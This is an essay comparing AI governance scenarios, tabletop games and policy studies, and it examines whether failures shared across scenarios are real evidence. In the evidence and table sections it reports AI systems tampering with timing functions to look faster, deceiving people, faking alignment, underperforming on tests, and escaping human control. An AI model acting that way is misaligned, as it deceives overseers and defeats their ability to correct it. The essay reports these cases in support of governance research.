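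In Big AI, three American companies control roughly 85 percent of the market for advanced AI, and no single event separates the endings. In the Silicon Blackmail ending, the companies threaten to leave the EU if it tightens its data rules, and the EU backs down. They then use the same threat against American states that propose to audit AI systems used in hiring and lending. The Agent Economy ending is about lost jobs, with AI agents doing an estimated 40 percent of the mental work in the American economy by 2029. Both endings could happen in the same future, so comparing them reveals little about any one decision. The Take-off endings depend on whether the AI systems share their developers' goals, which nobody at FrontierAI can reliably check.

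Someone's decision determines which ending happens in at most two of the five pairs. When a fact determines it, as in The Plateau, a government cannot choose the better ending and needs a policy that works in both.

The Centre for Future Generations also got informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. In both arms-race stories, China steals American models, pools its companies' computing power and builds a huge campus near a large power plant. Because the projects were in contact, these are not two independent opinions.

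### What a pair of endings can show

Since both endings share a past, a reader can see what one choice makes possible. In *AI 2027*, the vote to slow down gives outside researchers time to question Agent-4 and lets OpenBrain replace it with a system whose reasoning people can follow. The vote is close enough that the motion would have failed if two of the six members had voted the other way, so whoever chose the committee's members earlier also had a great deal of influence over the result.

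The two endings make the vote's effect look larger than it is, though, because the authors wrote them to answer different questions. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible, and then asked for the slowdown ending what would be most likely to leave humans in control. The AI Futures Project notes that the slowdown ending was harder to write because the authors were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. They also think they made optimistic assumptions in it about how well the technical safety work would go, according to a passage quoted in *AI 202X*, a later scenario that builds on theirs.

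A committee could also slow down and still fail to make the AI safe, or race ahead and get lucky. *AI 2027* doesn't include an ending for either case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing leads to disaster 70 percent of the time and slowing down 50 percent of the time. Voting to slow down would then reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. That is a very good reason to slow down, but the difference is much smaller than a reader would infer from one ending in which nearly everyone dies and another in which they live. A fair comparison would need the most plausible ending for each choice, or several endings for each.

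Both endings also share the assumptions made before the split. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it at first, so one committee can largely set the pace for the country. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals are only one month behind. If OpenBrain alone slowed down there, it would lose its lead within weeks. A decision covering all three companies would probably have to come from the government.

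### Scenario scrutiny

After *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project turned from making predictions to making recommendations. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that anyone with a plan for advanced AI should try to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better. Unlike a stress test, which starts from an existing scenario, this method requires the person proposing the policy to write one, and failing to do so is a warning sign.

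The essay describes several weaknesses that this can expose. Some proposals have little content. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may try to describe it and find they have no idea who would do what. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. Retraining programmes helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but AGI could also do the jobs for which people were retraining. Plans to "beat China" to AGI often don't say what happens after the US wins. The essay quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the US would do with a one-year lead before China caught up.

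A plan may also miss the main problem. Suppose a law makes AI developers liable for harm, and OpenBrain suspects that Agent-4 is dangerous but leads DeepCent by only two months. The law might have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it would do little to reduce the pressure to keep using Agent-4. The authors accept that liability could still be worthwhile as part of a larger package. They suggest that its supporters find a scenario in which it makes a difference, then ask how likely that scenario is and how contrived they had to make it.

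Optimistic assumptions about other people's behaviour are harder to notice. The essay checks for them by asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. For example, countries that sign an AI agreement will probably look for ways around it. One reader objected that governments often act out of ego or whim, and pointed to Donald Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls. The essay allows for actors who fail to pursue their interests, if the writer explains why. This makes such assumptions visible, but a writer could still use it to justify almost anything.

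The authors' best example is a mistake they made while writing their next scenario, in which they wanted the US and China to pause AI development before either had a system that could outperform the best human programmers. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying that both sides had stopped, and that much of this technology did not exist. So they went back and added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. This also changed what they think people should work on now. Putting dates on events made them notice that the work had to begin years earlier, although anyone could have asked how to verify a pause without writing a scenario.

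The essay acknowledges that readers of a scenario cannot tell which details the authors are sure of, or which ones matter to the argument, because frequent percentages would make the story tedious. The authors recommend footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements. Scenarios also take a long time to read, so the authors suggest giving busy policymakers a short list of the main ideas.

False confidence is a more serious problem. Writers who have worked out many details may feel surer of their views while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. Outside reviewers can point out some of the gaps. The group thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring, or becoming too attached to one path. It also warns that writing out a scenario in detail can make it seem more likely. Its remedy is to favour robust policies and to write several scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.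 Writing several scenarios is probably the most useful remedy, but also the one that takes the most work. The group's next scenario took up most of its time for a year.

### Plan A

That scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". According to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, its six named authors include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. They call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

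The main branch point is the US presidential election of 2028. Congress has passed a modest AI Transparency Act in 2027, and AI has become a leading campaign issue. In a podcast for Lawfare, Kokotajlo went through five policies that the candidates debate:

- **Plan D:** American companies race at full speed.
- **Plan C:** The US slows down by a few months for safety but keeps its lead over China.
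- **Plan B:** The US slows down a little and also holds China back, with anything from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes.
- **Plan S:** The US and China agree to shut development down.
- **Plan A:** The US and China agree to develop AI slowly and openly, and each can check what the other is doing.

The scenario does not name the winner of the election. Whoever is elected carries out the policy they campaigned on, and the main story follows a president who chose Plan A. Kokotajlo mentioned another option that is not on the list, in which the US slows down on its own and hopes China will follow.

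Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to Plan A, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. Each country still regulates its own companies. Developers must publish their research and training methods, but customers' conversations stay private. The two countries gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s. They then pause at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work on safety.

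The authors estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. They assume that China would hide the rest and use them for a secret military project. They calculate that this project would need more than a decade to become decisive, which is one reason the plan cannot continue for fifty years. China has an incentive to sign because it shares some American fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

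Alexander explains that the authors allowed America to be wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries follow their own interests and try to cheat. The equilibrium test therefore applies to China but not to the American president. That is reasonable for advice to the US government, which needs to know what would happen if it followed the advice, but it means the story is no evidence that a president would follow it. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if such a plan is carried out.

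One reader of the announcement objected that the authors assume political leaders will, by 2028, see AI as a race to superintelligence that is inseparable from relations with China, whereas most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues. The reader also thought the authors had left out a major option, a US government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argued that the companies are unpopular, that the Defense Production Act might provide the legal authority, and that a candidate who promised a takeover could win more support than one who promised a complicated treaty. This second objection is strong, particularly since the president in *AI 2027* uses the same law to break up OpenBrain's competitors.

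Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it would be easier to pass and would make an agreement with China more likely. He also argues, in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. This order of events makes the politics more believable, but it does not explain why a government that had begun to control the companies would stop short of taking them over.

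Another objection is that if the agreement collapsed, a renewed race would have far more computing power behind it, because under Plan A the world keeps building data centres for years. Kevin Frazier, the podcast's host, described this with the phrase "dry tinder", borrowed from Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. Kokotajlo agrees that this is dangerous, and guesses that 100 times as much computing power would make research about ten times faster. The plan's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the data centres built since the deal would be destroyed if it broke down, returning both countries to roughly the computing power they started with.

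The story's economics make that threat hard to believe. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and most people depend on a citizens' dividend funded by AI and robots. Alexander adds that the dividend is pegged to computing power. If the deal collapsed then, perhaps because of a crisis over Taiwan, an American president would have to accept losing most of the data centres behind that income. A president who follows incentives, as everyone else in the story does, would have good reason to protect them.

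## Comparing scenarios for failures they share

In *AI 2027*, CFG's Arms Race and the first attempt at *AI 2040*, an agreement between the US and China fails because it is hard to verify. Whether this pattern suggests that verification would probably fail in reality depends on why it fails in each story and how the stories came to resemble each other.

### A table of tasks and failures

To compare scenarios, an analyst can draw a table with a row for each scenario and a column for each governance task. Five tasks cover most of what a government has to do about a dangerous AI system: notice the danger, have the authority to act, act in time, verify that others comply, and recover if something goes wrong. The analyst works through one scenario at a time and writes in each cell what fails and why. Some cells should record that the task goes well, because if none do, the scenario writers may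 have been looking only for disasters.

Analysts need to record the causes of failures because scenarios can share an outcome without sharing a cause. In both audit stories from the start, outsiders end up relying on whatever the companies tell them. This happens under the audit law because the agency cannot hire competent examiners, and under the voluntary pledge because nobody has a legal right to the companies' records. Higher salaries would help the agency hire examiners, but they would not give examiners access to records under the voluntary pledge.

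If a failure has the same cause in every scenario, one policy may prevent it in all of them. But if the analyst is wrong about that cause, there is no longer a reason to expect the failure in any of them. A failure whose cause differs between scenarios takes more policies to prevent, but the case for worrying about it does not depend on being right about a single cause.

### Four trajectories from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

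*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four institutional trajectories. Barnett and Scher work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

In Light-Touch, private companies keep developing AI with little government intervention, much as they did in 2025. In the US National Project, the American government takes control of domestic development and races to build superintelligence, hoping to gain a decisive military advantage. In Threat of Sabotage, the US and China keep each other's AI weak by threatening to attack dangerous projects, by means ranging from hacking to destroying data centres. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, then use them, possibly for decades.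 Barnett and Scher favour the last and call the others "reckless and dangerous".

The paper does not use the five tasks. It discusses the difficulties of each trajectory alongside a list of about 400 research questions, and the table below sorts some of those difficulties by task. Many of the cells are therefore concerns that the paper raises as open questions, without showing that the failure would happen.

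| Trajectory | Noticing | Authority | Acting in time | Verifying | Recovering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Officials may miss the danger, because developers decide what to test and report | Company leaders are in charge, and the government has few controls | Companies race each other and leave little time to fix problems | Inspectors cannot reliably tell a safe model from a misaligned one | Open releases and theft put capable models in many hands, which makes a later pause harder |
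| US National Project | Staff may miss the danger, because advanced AI could fake good behaviour | The government has it at home, but leaders could use it to seize power | Fear of losing to China discourages a halt | Americans may misjudge China's progress, because developers can make models underperform on tests | People may be unable to regain control from a misaligned superintelligence |
| Threat of Sabotage | States may miss a project that needs few chips | Nobody has shared authority, and leaders may shrink from carrying out a threat | A rival may pull ahead before anyone can sabotage its project | States would struggle to confirm that a rival has deleted a powerful model | Sabotage could escalate into war |
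| Off Switch and Halt | Officials have to foresee dangerous capabilities, because reacting may be too late | Governments may never create it, because they disagree about the risk | The infrastructure for a long halt would not be ready at once | Better algorithms could make dangerous training possible on chips that nobody monitors | The halt gives researchers time, but a change of government could end it |

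The verification column lists a failure for every scenario, but the causes differ. Threat of Sabotage and the Halt both depend on watching large stocks of chips, so they get harder to sustain if developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Closer tracking of chips would help in both, but not under Light-Touch, where an inspector with full access to a model still cannot tell whether its goals are safe. The National Project has no agreement to verify. Instead, the American government needs its intelligence agencies to find out how far ahead of China it is.

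The failures in the column for acting in time come closer to sharing one cause, competition. Companies race each other under Light-Touch, and countries race each other in the National Project. Sabotage is also a kind of race, in which a state tries to detect a rival's project before the rival finishes it. The Halt would remove the competition, but only after governments had agreed to halt.

Barnett and Scher also rate each trajectory on four risks. One is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

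| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Lock-in is the only risk that Barnett and Scher never rate as low in any of their four trajectories. They rate loss of control as low in at least one, even though they worry most about extinction. Their preferred trajectory still gets a middling score for lock-in, and they acknowledge that whoever controls the world's computing power during a long halt could use it to rule as an autocrat.

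These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, which they say follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios. They do not attach probabilities to "High" or "Mid", so nobody can add the ratings up or calculate how much worse one trajectory is than another.

A single future could also pass through three of the four rows, so a failure that occurs in three rows does not necessarily occur in three different futures. Light-Touch could turn into a National Project, which could turn into a Halt if its leaders became alarmed. Two countries that watched each other closely enough to make threats of sabotage credible would already have much of what an off switch requires. Barnett and Scher's diagram of these transitions leaves out every branch that ends in catastrophe.

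### What three organisations concluded from their own scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* lists five themes that its staff found across their scenarios: AI may speed up its own development, futures without disruption are unlikely, safety techniques will come under growing pressure, AI may concentrate power, and societies need to become more resilient. The main failure is that governments make rules more slowly than AI changes. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, while AI systems can change substantially in months. The centre wants governments to hire more technical experts, revise rules faster, and pair their scenarios with quantified projections.

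CFG also describes why verification is a problem: satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the company inside is training a harmless language model or a military system. CFG expects that serious international cooperation may become feasible only after an incident bad enough to frighten political leaders.

GO-Science draws a broader conclusion from its 2026 scenarios. It warns that they are not predictions, then says in the next sentence that it is "clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030".

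The third set comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. In March 2025 it held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with Canada's Privy Council Office, and about 30 people from government, research and industry took part. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, combine five speeds of progress, two levels of human control over AI, and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. This makes 30 combinations, from which they chose five scenarios:

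- **AI Stall:** AI in 2030 is barely more capable than in 2026, but more reliable.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is much more capable and mostly controllable, and may be one breakthrough away from AGI.
- **Hypercompetition:** Two or more actors control superintelligent systems.
- **Hyperpower:** One actor controls superintelligence.
- **Rogue ASI:** Nobody controls it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

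Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including superintelligence within five years, and that managing the risks will probably require cooperation between rival powers.

All three organisations expect AI to have major effects even if technical progress slows. They agree on this more than on anything else, but a minister can do little with it, because "profound impact" could mean a collapse in office jobs or a boom in medical research.

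Their agreement that AI could concentrate power is more useful, because they describe different ways it could happen. CFG worries about companies that control chips and data centres, and about AI workforces built to obey one leader, who would no longer need the cooperation of officials or soldiers. In Hyperpower, the danger comes from a single country or company with a lead that no rival can overcome. Barnett and Scher fear both a power grab inside a national project and the abuse of central control over chips. These dangers could all be real, and ruling out one would leave the others.

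Power does not become concentrated in every scenario. In AI Stall, companies in most countries catch up with the leaders, open models spread, and prices fall until anyone with a phone can afford a capable system. The scenarios suggest that power becomes concentrated when one developer stays ahead or a government centralises control, but may not when progress stalls and competitors catch up.

The CIGI scenarios also show how a recommendation can work well in one scenario and badly in another. If AI stalls, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to encourage people to adopt it widely. In the Precarious Precipice scenario, they warn that a country that adopts AI too slowly will fall behind, while one that adopts it too widely may create new weak points in critical systems and gradually push people out of decisions. They doubt that a country could keep to a sensible middle course unless others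 accepted similar limits.

### What agreement says about probability

Suppose that the scenarios in a set do not overlap and together have coverage *c*. Suppose also that a failure F happens with probability *q* in each of them. In the futures that nobody wrote down, F happens with some unknown probability *r*. The overall probability of F is then

P(F) = cq + (1 − c)r

Since *r* can be anything from 0 to 1, P(F) lies between cq and cq + (1 − c).

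With coverage of 0.3 and a 90 percent chance of failure in every scenario, the lower limit is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the upper limit is 0.27 + 0.7 = 0.97. So even if every scenario very probably ends in the same failure, that failure could be fairly unlikely or almost certain. Coverage of 0.3 is about the minimum implied by Korinek's three scenarios and is not a pessimistic choice.

The two limits are always 1 − c apart, whatever the value of *q*, so only more coverage brings them closer together. If the failure were certain in every scenario, the limits would rise to 0.30 and 1.00 but remain 0.70 apart. An analyst who accepts *q* = 0.9 and knows nothing about the unwritten futures would need scenarios that cover at least 56 percent of the probability (0.5 ÷ 0.9) to show that the failure is more likely than not.

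An analyst could narrow the range by estimating *r*. If the failure has a 20 percent chance in the unwritten futures, its overall chance is 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41 percent. But the 20 percent estimate is a forecast about futures the scenarios don't describe, so the analyst has to base it on something else.

When the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) announced its findings, it claimed much more than its scenarios support. Its analysis calls non-disruptive futures unlikely, but its press release is titled *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. The release relies on the finding that significant transformation lies ahead "across all scenarios examined". That finding would rule out business as usual only if the scenarios covered every possible future and transformation were certain in each. CFG does not claim this. *The future of AI* says that the scenarios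 were chosen partly to be diverse and thought-provoking, criteria that a future in which little changes does not meet.

### When the convergence is false

Even the modest claim that a failure occurs in several different futures can be wrong. The writers may have assumed the failure from the start, the futures may be less different than they look, or the writers may have got their ideas from each other.

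Barnett and Scher largely assume loss of control in the MIRI comparison. They regard it as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and they refer readers elsewhere for the argument. Given that assumption, the risk must be high where companies or governments race to build superintelligence and low where everybody stops, so the comparison cannot be evidence for the assumption. Readers who already accept it can still use the comparison to see which trajectories would leave time to solve the problem.

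This assumption may be true, but it needs evidence from outside the scenarios, and some exists. CFG cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model tampered with timing functions so that its programs appeared to run faster. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite experiments in which AI systems deceived people or pretended to share their developers' goals. These results make it more plausible that developers could miss a dangerous system. They do not show that a superintelligent system would take control, and neither would repeating the assumption in more scenarios.

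CFG's theme that AI may speed up its own development partly reflects how CFG chose its scenarios. Two of its exclusion rules applied only to combinations in which AI research is not automated. Research is automated in half of the original 512 combinations but in 168 (80 percent) of the 210 that remained, so CFG's staff chose from a pool in which automated research was already the usual case. The theme also has separate support from estimates CFG cites by Epoch AI, a research group, that each year the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these amount to a 12- to 15-fold annual increase. CFG calls this a gain in capability, but it is an increase in the inputs to training, and capability need not rise in proportion.

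Readers looking for other shared assumptions can start with the background chapter from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which sets out the technical, social and geopolitical trends that underlie all the Centre's scenarios.

Another check is to remove scenarios from the set and see which conclusions still hold. Barnett and Scher rate misuse as a low risk in every trajectory except Light-Touch, so their case for worrying about misuse depends on that one trajectory. Lock-in remains at least a middling risk whichever trajectory is removed. Three of the five CIGI scenarios share the assumption that superintelligence arrives by 2030, so it makes sense to remove them together. The recommendations for the other two still include international cooperation, but its purpose changes. Governments would cooperate mainly to limit cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous weapons and, in the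 Precarious Precipice scenario, also to prepare for a sudden jump in capability. "International cooperation" therefore covers several tasks, and a treaty written for one might do little for the others.

Adding a scenario can be as revealing as removing one. Slow adoption is the obvious one to add, since these sets mostly assume that people will use capable AI once they have it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. GO-Science concedes that it has no scenario with highly capable AI and low adoption. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe AI Stall as the lower bound of what could happen, but they assume that people adopt AI faster than they adopted electricity or the internet, because it arrives over connections and devices they already have. So AI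 Stall is a lower bound only on how capable AI becomes. A lower bound on how much AI changes society would also need slow adoption, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota list the rate of adoption among the variables they mostly left out.

Suppose that by 2030 AI can do a great deal of office work, but hospitals are waiting for their insurers, ministries are waiting for procurement rules, and checking the output takes many companies most of the time they hoped to save. The labour-market disruption CFG describes would then be mild. Its timing problem would shrink too, since a law that takes three years to pass could be in place before most people were affected.

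Other failures would remain possible even if adoption were slow. Inspectors would still be unable to see what a developer was training. A developer could also automate its research with its own models while other businesses were slow to adopt AI, and Barnett and Scher warn that misaligned systems could do harm while only their developer is using them. Because these failures require only a single developer, they are stronger candidates for convergent failures than those that require millions of users, although they still depend on how capable the developer's models become.

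Finally, agreement between organisations counts for less if they learned from each other. CFG got feedback from the *AI 2027* project while writing, and recommends that its readers look at *AI 2027* and a set of scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite *AI 2027* and CFG's scenarios as examples of the genre. Barnett and Scher cite *AI 2027* on how soon AI could match people at most mental work. Their idea of mutual sabotage, like the CIGI report's, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.

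This doesn't show that anyone copied a conclusion, but if all these groups describe sabotage between the US and China, readers should count it as one idea that spread, not as several separate discoveries. In the formula, shared futures also count only once. Two sets of scenarios that each cover 30 percent of the probability cover 60 percent together if they have no futures in common, but still only 30 percent if they describe the same ones.

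The same applies to discussions based on a ready-made set of scenarios. Participants in the Ottawa workshop received the scenarios in a background paper beforehand, so any agreement among them partly reflected CIGI's choice of scenarios. GO-Science hopes that its five scenarios will become a shared baseline for thinking about AI across the British government. That would make departments' plans easier to compare and combine, but if several departments reached the same conclusion, they might all have drawn it from those scenarios.

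### Fifteen scenarios and five universities

Most of the comparisons above depend on how someone interprets a story. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) replaces much of that interpretation with fixed rules. Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia, including their policies on assessment, privacy, research and appeals. He finished checking the results in August 2026.

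He wrote 15 scenarios in five families: assessment, representation and identity, group work, research, and AI that the university builds into its own systems. Each family has three steps, in which AI first helps a person, then does a task the person hands it, and finally acts largely on its own. In assessment, for example, a student gets help with a draft, then has AI produce the assignment, then leaves it to complete a whole semester's work. Testing every university against every scenario gave 75 cases.

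Poudyal scored each case from 0 to 3 on six points: whether the documents recognise the situation, give somebody the authority to decide, are consistent, provide a procedure that an affected person can follow, and protect the relevant rights, and whether the rules can adapt. He did not add up the scores, because a clear statement of principle does not make up for having nobody who can make the decision. A case could pass if the documents either contained a specific and complete answer or gave a named person or body the discretion to decide, with criteria, a procedure and a way to appeal. Poudyal fixed the documents, the scenarios and the scoring rules before evaluating the cases.

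| What the AI does | Specific answer | Structured discretion | No complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a person | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Carries out a task it is given | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Acts largely on its own | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The policies had a complete answer in 16 of the 25 cases where AI only helped, in four where someone delegated a task to it, and in none where it acted on its own. Overall, 55 of the 75 cases had no complete answer. Contradictions between the documents were almost never the reason, and Poudyal found no direct ones.

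He found a gap in authority in 50 cases. In each, the documents named somebody, such as a lecturer or a committee, but only in general terms, without adequate criteria or a process for the decision. Of the 55 cases without a complete answer, five were near misses in which nothing essential was missing outright. The other 50 were serious failures, and all of them included a gap in authority. The documents lacked an essential protection in 19 cases, did not recognise something the case concerned in 15, and offered no usable procedure in 13. Appointing an AI officer would not have solved the problem unless the university also wrote down what the officer could decide, on what grounds, and who would hear an appeal.

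This convergent failure has one cause and deserves the same tests as the others. It is partly a product of the scoring, because Poudyal counts merely generic authority as a serious failure, and in 30 of the 50 cases that was the only serious failure. Under a laxer rule that counted a serious failure only when the documents named nobody, those 30 cases would become near misses. They would still lack a complete answer, but some policies would appear to break down later. The total failure at the third step is only partly built into the scoring. A specific answer does require documents that explicitly recognise the scenario, which few universities will have written for AI that acts alone. But a general clause that gave a committee real powers and a proper procedure could have passed without mentioning AI of this kind, and Poudyal found no such clause.

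At the second step, all four complete answers for delegated tasks concern assessment, where universities have long had rules about who did the work. Without that family of scenarios, the policies fail in all 20 remaining cases. Assessment also breaks the general pattern. Subtracting the other families from the totals leaves two of the five universities with a complete answer about AI that helps with a draft, and four with one about AI that produces the assignment. It is presumably easier for a university to say what happens to a student who did none of the work than to say how much help is too much.

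The universities did worst on representation and identity. None had a complete answer even for a student who privately uses AI to help follow a lecture, let alone for AI that attends class in a student's place or speaks for the student in an appeal. They had rules about privacy, attendance and appeals, but nobody had connected them.

Poudyal acknowledges the study's limits. He wrote the scenarios, scored all the cases and audited the scores himself, and no one else scored the cases to see whether the results would match. He also ran the quality check in which all his scenarios did well. Five universities in one state do not represent Australia. He included the scenarios in which AI acts alone to stress-test the policies, so their share of the 75 cases does not indicate how often such events will happen.

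He also read only public documents. A university may have internal procedures he could not see, and its staff may deal sensibly with a case that no policy covers or ignore a policy that looks complete on paper. Poudyal suggests that later studies compare his results with interviews, simulated decisions and how universities handle real cases.

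## Whether players in games and simulations reach the same failures

In a written scenario, the author decides what the minister does, how the company responds and whether the law works. In a game, those decisions are made by players who have different goals and have not seen the author's ending. If they still reach the same failure, that is better evidence than another story by the same author. How much better depends on whether they had a real chance of reaching a different outcome.

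### How a governance game runs

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) defines a role-play game as one in which people take on roles and act out a situation realistically to find out what future their strategies might lead to. The organisers write a starting scenario and give each player or team a role with its own goals, and perhaps some information that the others lack. Many games then proceed in turns. The teams plan and submit their moves, and an umpire works out how the moves affect each other and announces the new situation. Between turns, the umpire may jump ahead several years to bring in more capable AI. At the end, the players step out of their roles for a debrief on what went wrong and what would have helped.

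Suppose four people play the first audit story from the start as a game, taking the roles of the minister, the head of the new audit agency, the chief executive of an AI developer and the director of the hospital chain. In the written story, the agency could not hire competent examiners. In the game, the chief executive offers to lend the agency twenty of the company's engineers free of charge, and the agency head accepts because she has no other way to staff the audits. The agency now has the expertise, but its examiners expect to return to the company they are examining. Outsiders still depend on the company, in a way the author never thought of, and a policy that only filled the agency's vacancies would not help.

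The main advantage of a game is that players can find such moves, which is why the AI Futures Project ran tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*. But the umpire affects the outcome as much as any player does. The umpire has to forecast whether the borrowed engineers would report honestly, and that ruling determines whether the audits work in the game.

The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2021) argues that the unguarded setting of a game also makes players more willing to explore risky ideas that go against norms and hierarchies. It adds that the EU turned to games after bureaucratic politics had taken over its more sophisticated foresight work. A junior official may well suggest something in a game that she would never put in a memo. But players don't lose elections or jobs because of a game, so they may also take risks that the people they represent would avoid.

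### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game in 2019. Its players represent governments, such as the US and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which are trying to build radically transformative AI. The designers had held 30 game events by the time *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* was published.

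The game's three lead facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. An outside party later questioned them in a structured way about what they had learned. They reported that races between the teams were destabilising, that international agreements often emerged but were hard to make robust, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

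The teams' racing is unsurprising, because the starting scenario has them all pursue transformative AI. The agreements are more interesting, because players reached them even though the game gave them reasons to compete, which makes the agreements harder to attribute to its design. Players also had trouble making agreements hold, and US–China agreements break down in several of the written scenarios too. To interpret this, one would need to know why the players' agreements failed. One could learn much about agreements from the failures if a player cheated or nobody could check compliance, but not if an umpire introduced a crisis that broke the agreement.

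The facilitators' method also has an obvious weakness, because it relied on three people's memories of what tended to happen in games they had run for years. The outside party could organize their recollections but could not recover what they had forgotten or never noticed. People remember a dramatic betrayal more easily than a dull game in which a treaty worked.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* lists education, raising awareness and promoting shared visions for beneficial AI among the purposes of role play, along with finding critical decision points and gaps in research. These are sensible goals for a workshop, but they make agreement among the players afterwards hard to interpret, because a game that successfully promotes a shared vision will produce agreement whether or not the vision is right.

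### RAND's Infinite Potential

RAND, where Herman Kahn developed the scenario method, now runs the largest series of these games. According to RAND's Rich Girven, his team held 52 games in about a year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios about AGI. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, who played for more than 1,400 person-hours in total. Each game lasts two hours, so the average game had 13 or 14 players.

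In RAND's US exercises, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials that considers security questions for the president. The players face an acute national or economic security crisis and must recommend what the government should do.

One RAND report covers 26 games played from June 2025 to February 2026. Each used one of five scenarios: an energy scenario set on the Korean Peninsula, European Energy, Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, or Business and Civil Society. The report is about a period in which governments might lose public legitimacy, economic stability and technical control of AI. Another RAND report covers 17 games played in Europe or using European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. A European Energy game played that winter would fit both descriptions, so adding the two totals could count some games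 twice.

In both reports, RAND's researchers drew their findings from what the players said about the main issues and the capabilities and prepared plans, or "playbooks", that a government should have. The findings are therefore the players' opinions after two hours in a simulated crisis. Those opinions may be good, but the games did not test whether a government with these capabilities would have done any better.

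RAND's reports on single scenarios show more concretely what players ask for. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis as priorities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers biological threats, lists monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, better biological surveillance and early warning, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence.

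Players in both scenarios, one involving robots and the other a virus, wanted to find out faster what was going on, which is the task of noticing the danger. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, by contrast, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest. The format may explain part of the difference. Players who enter a crisis knowing only what the organisers have told them will naturally want more information. They are less likely to feel the lack of an agency that takes three years to staff, because the game ends after two hours.

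Every game in the two larger reports also starts from a future in which AGI advances faster than governance, so players who conclude that governance is too slow are largely repeating the premise they were given. They can add detail about where the delay first causes problems, for example whether officials lack information, legal powers or a plan. RAND also asks the players which capabilities they need, and most people asked that question would name at least one.

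### Why 52 games are not 52 trials

The number of games makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Similar players, facing the same kind of crisis under the same organisers, will tend to produce similar results for reasons that have nothing to do with the real world. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the games are unrelated and 1 if every game merely repeats the others. For estimating how often something happens, *n* games with correlation ρ carry as much information as

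n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

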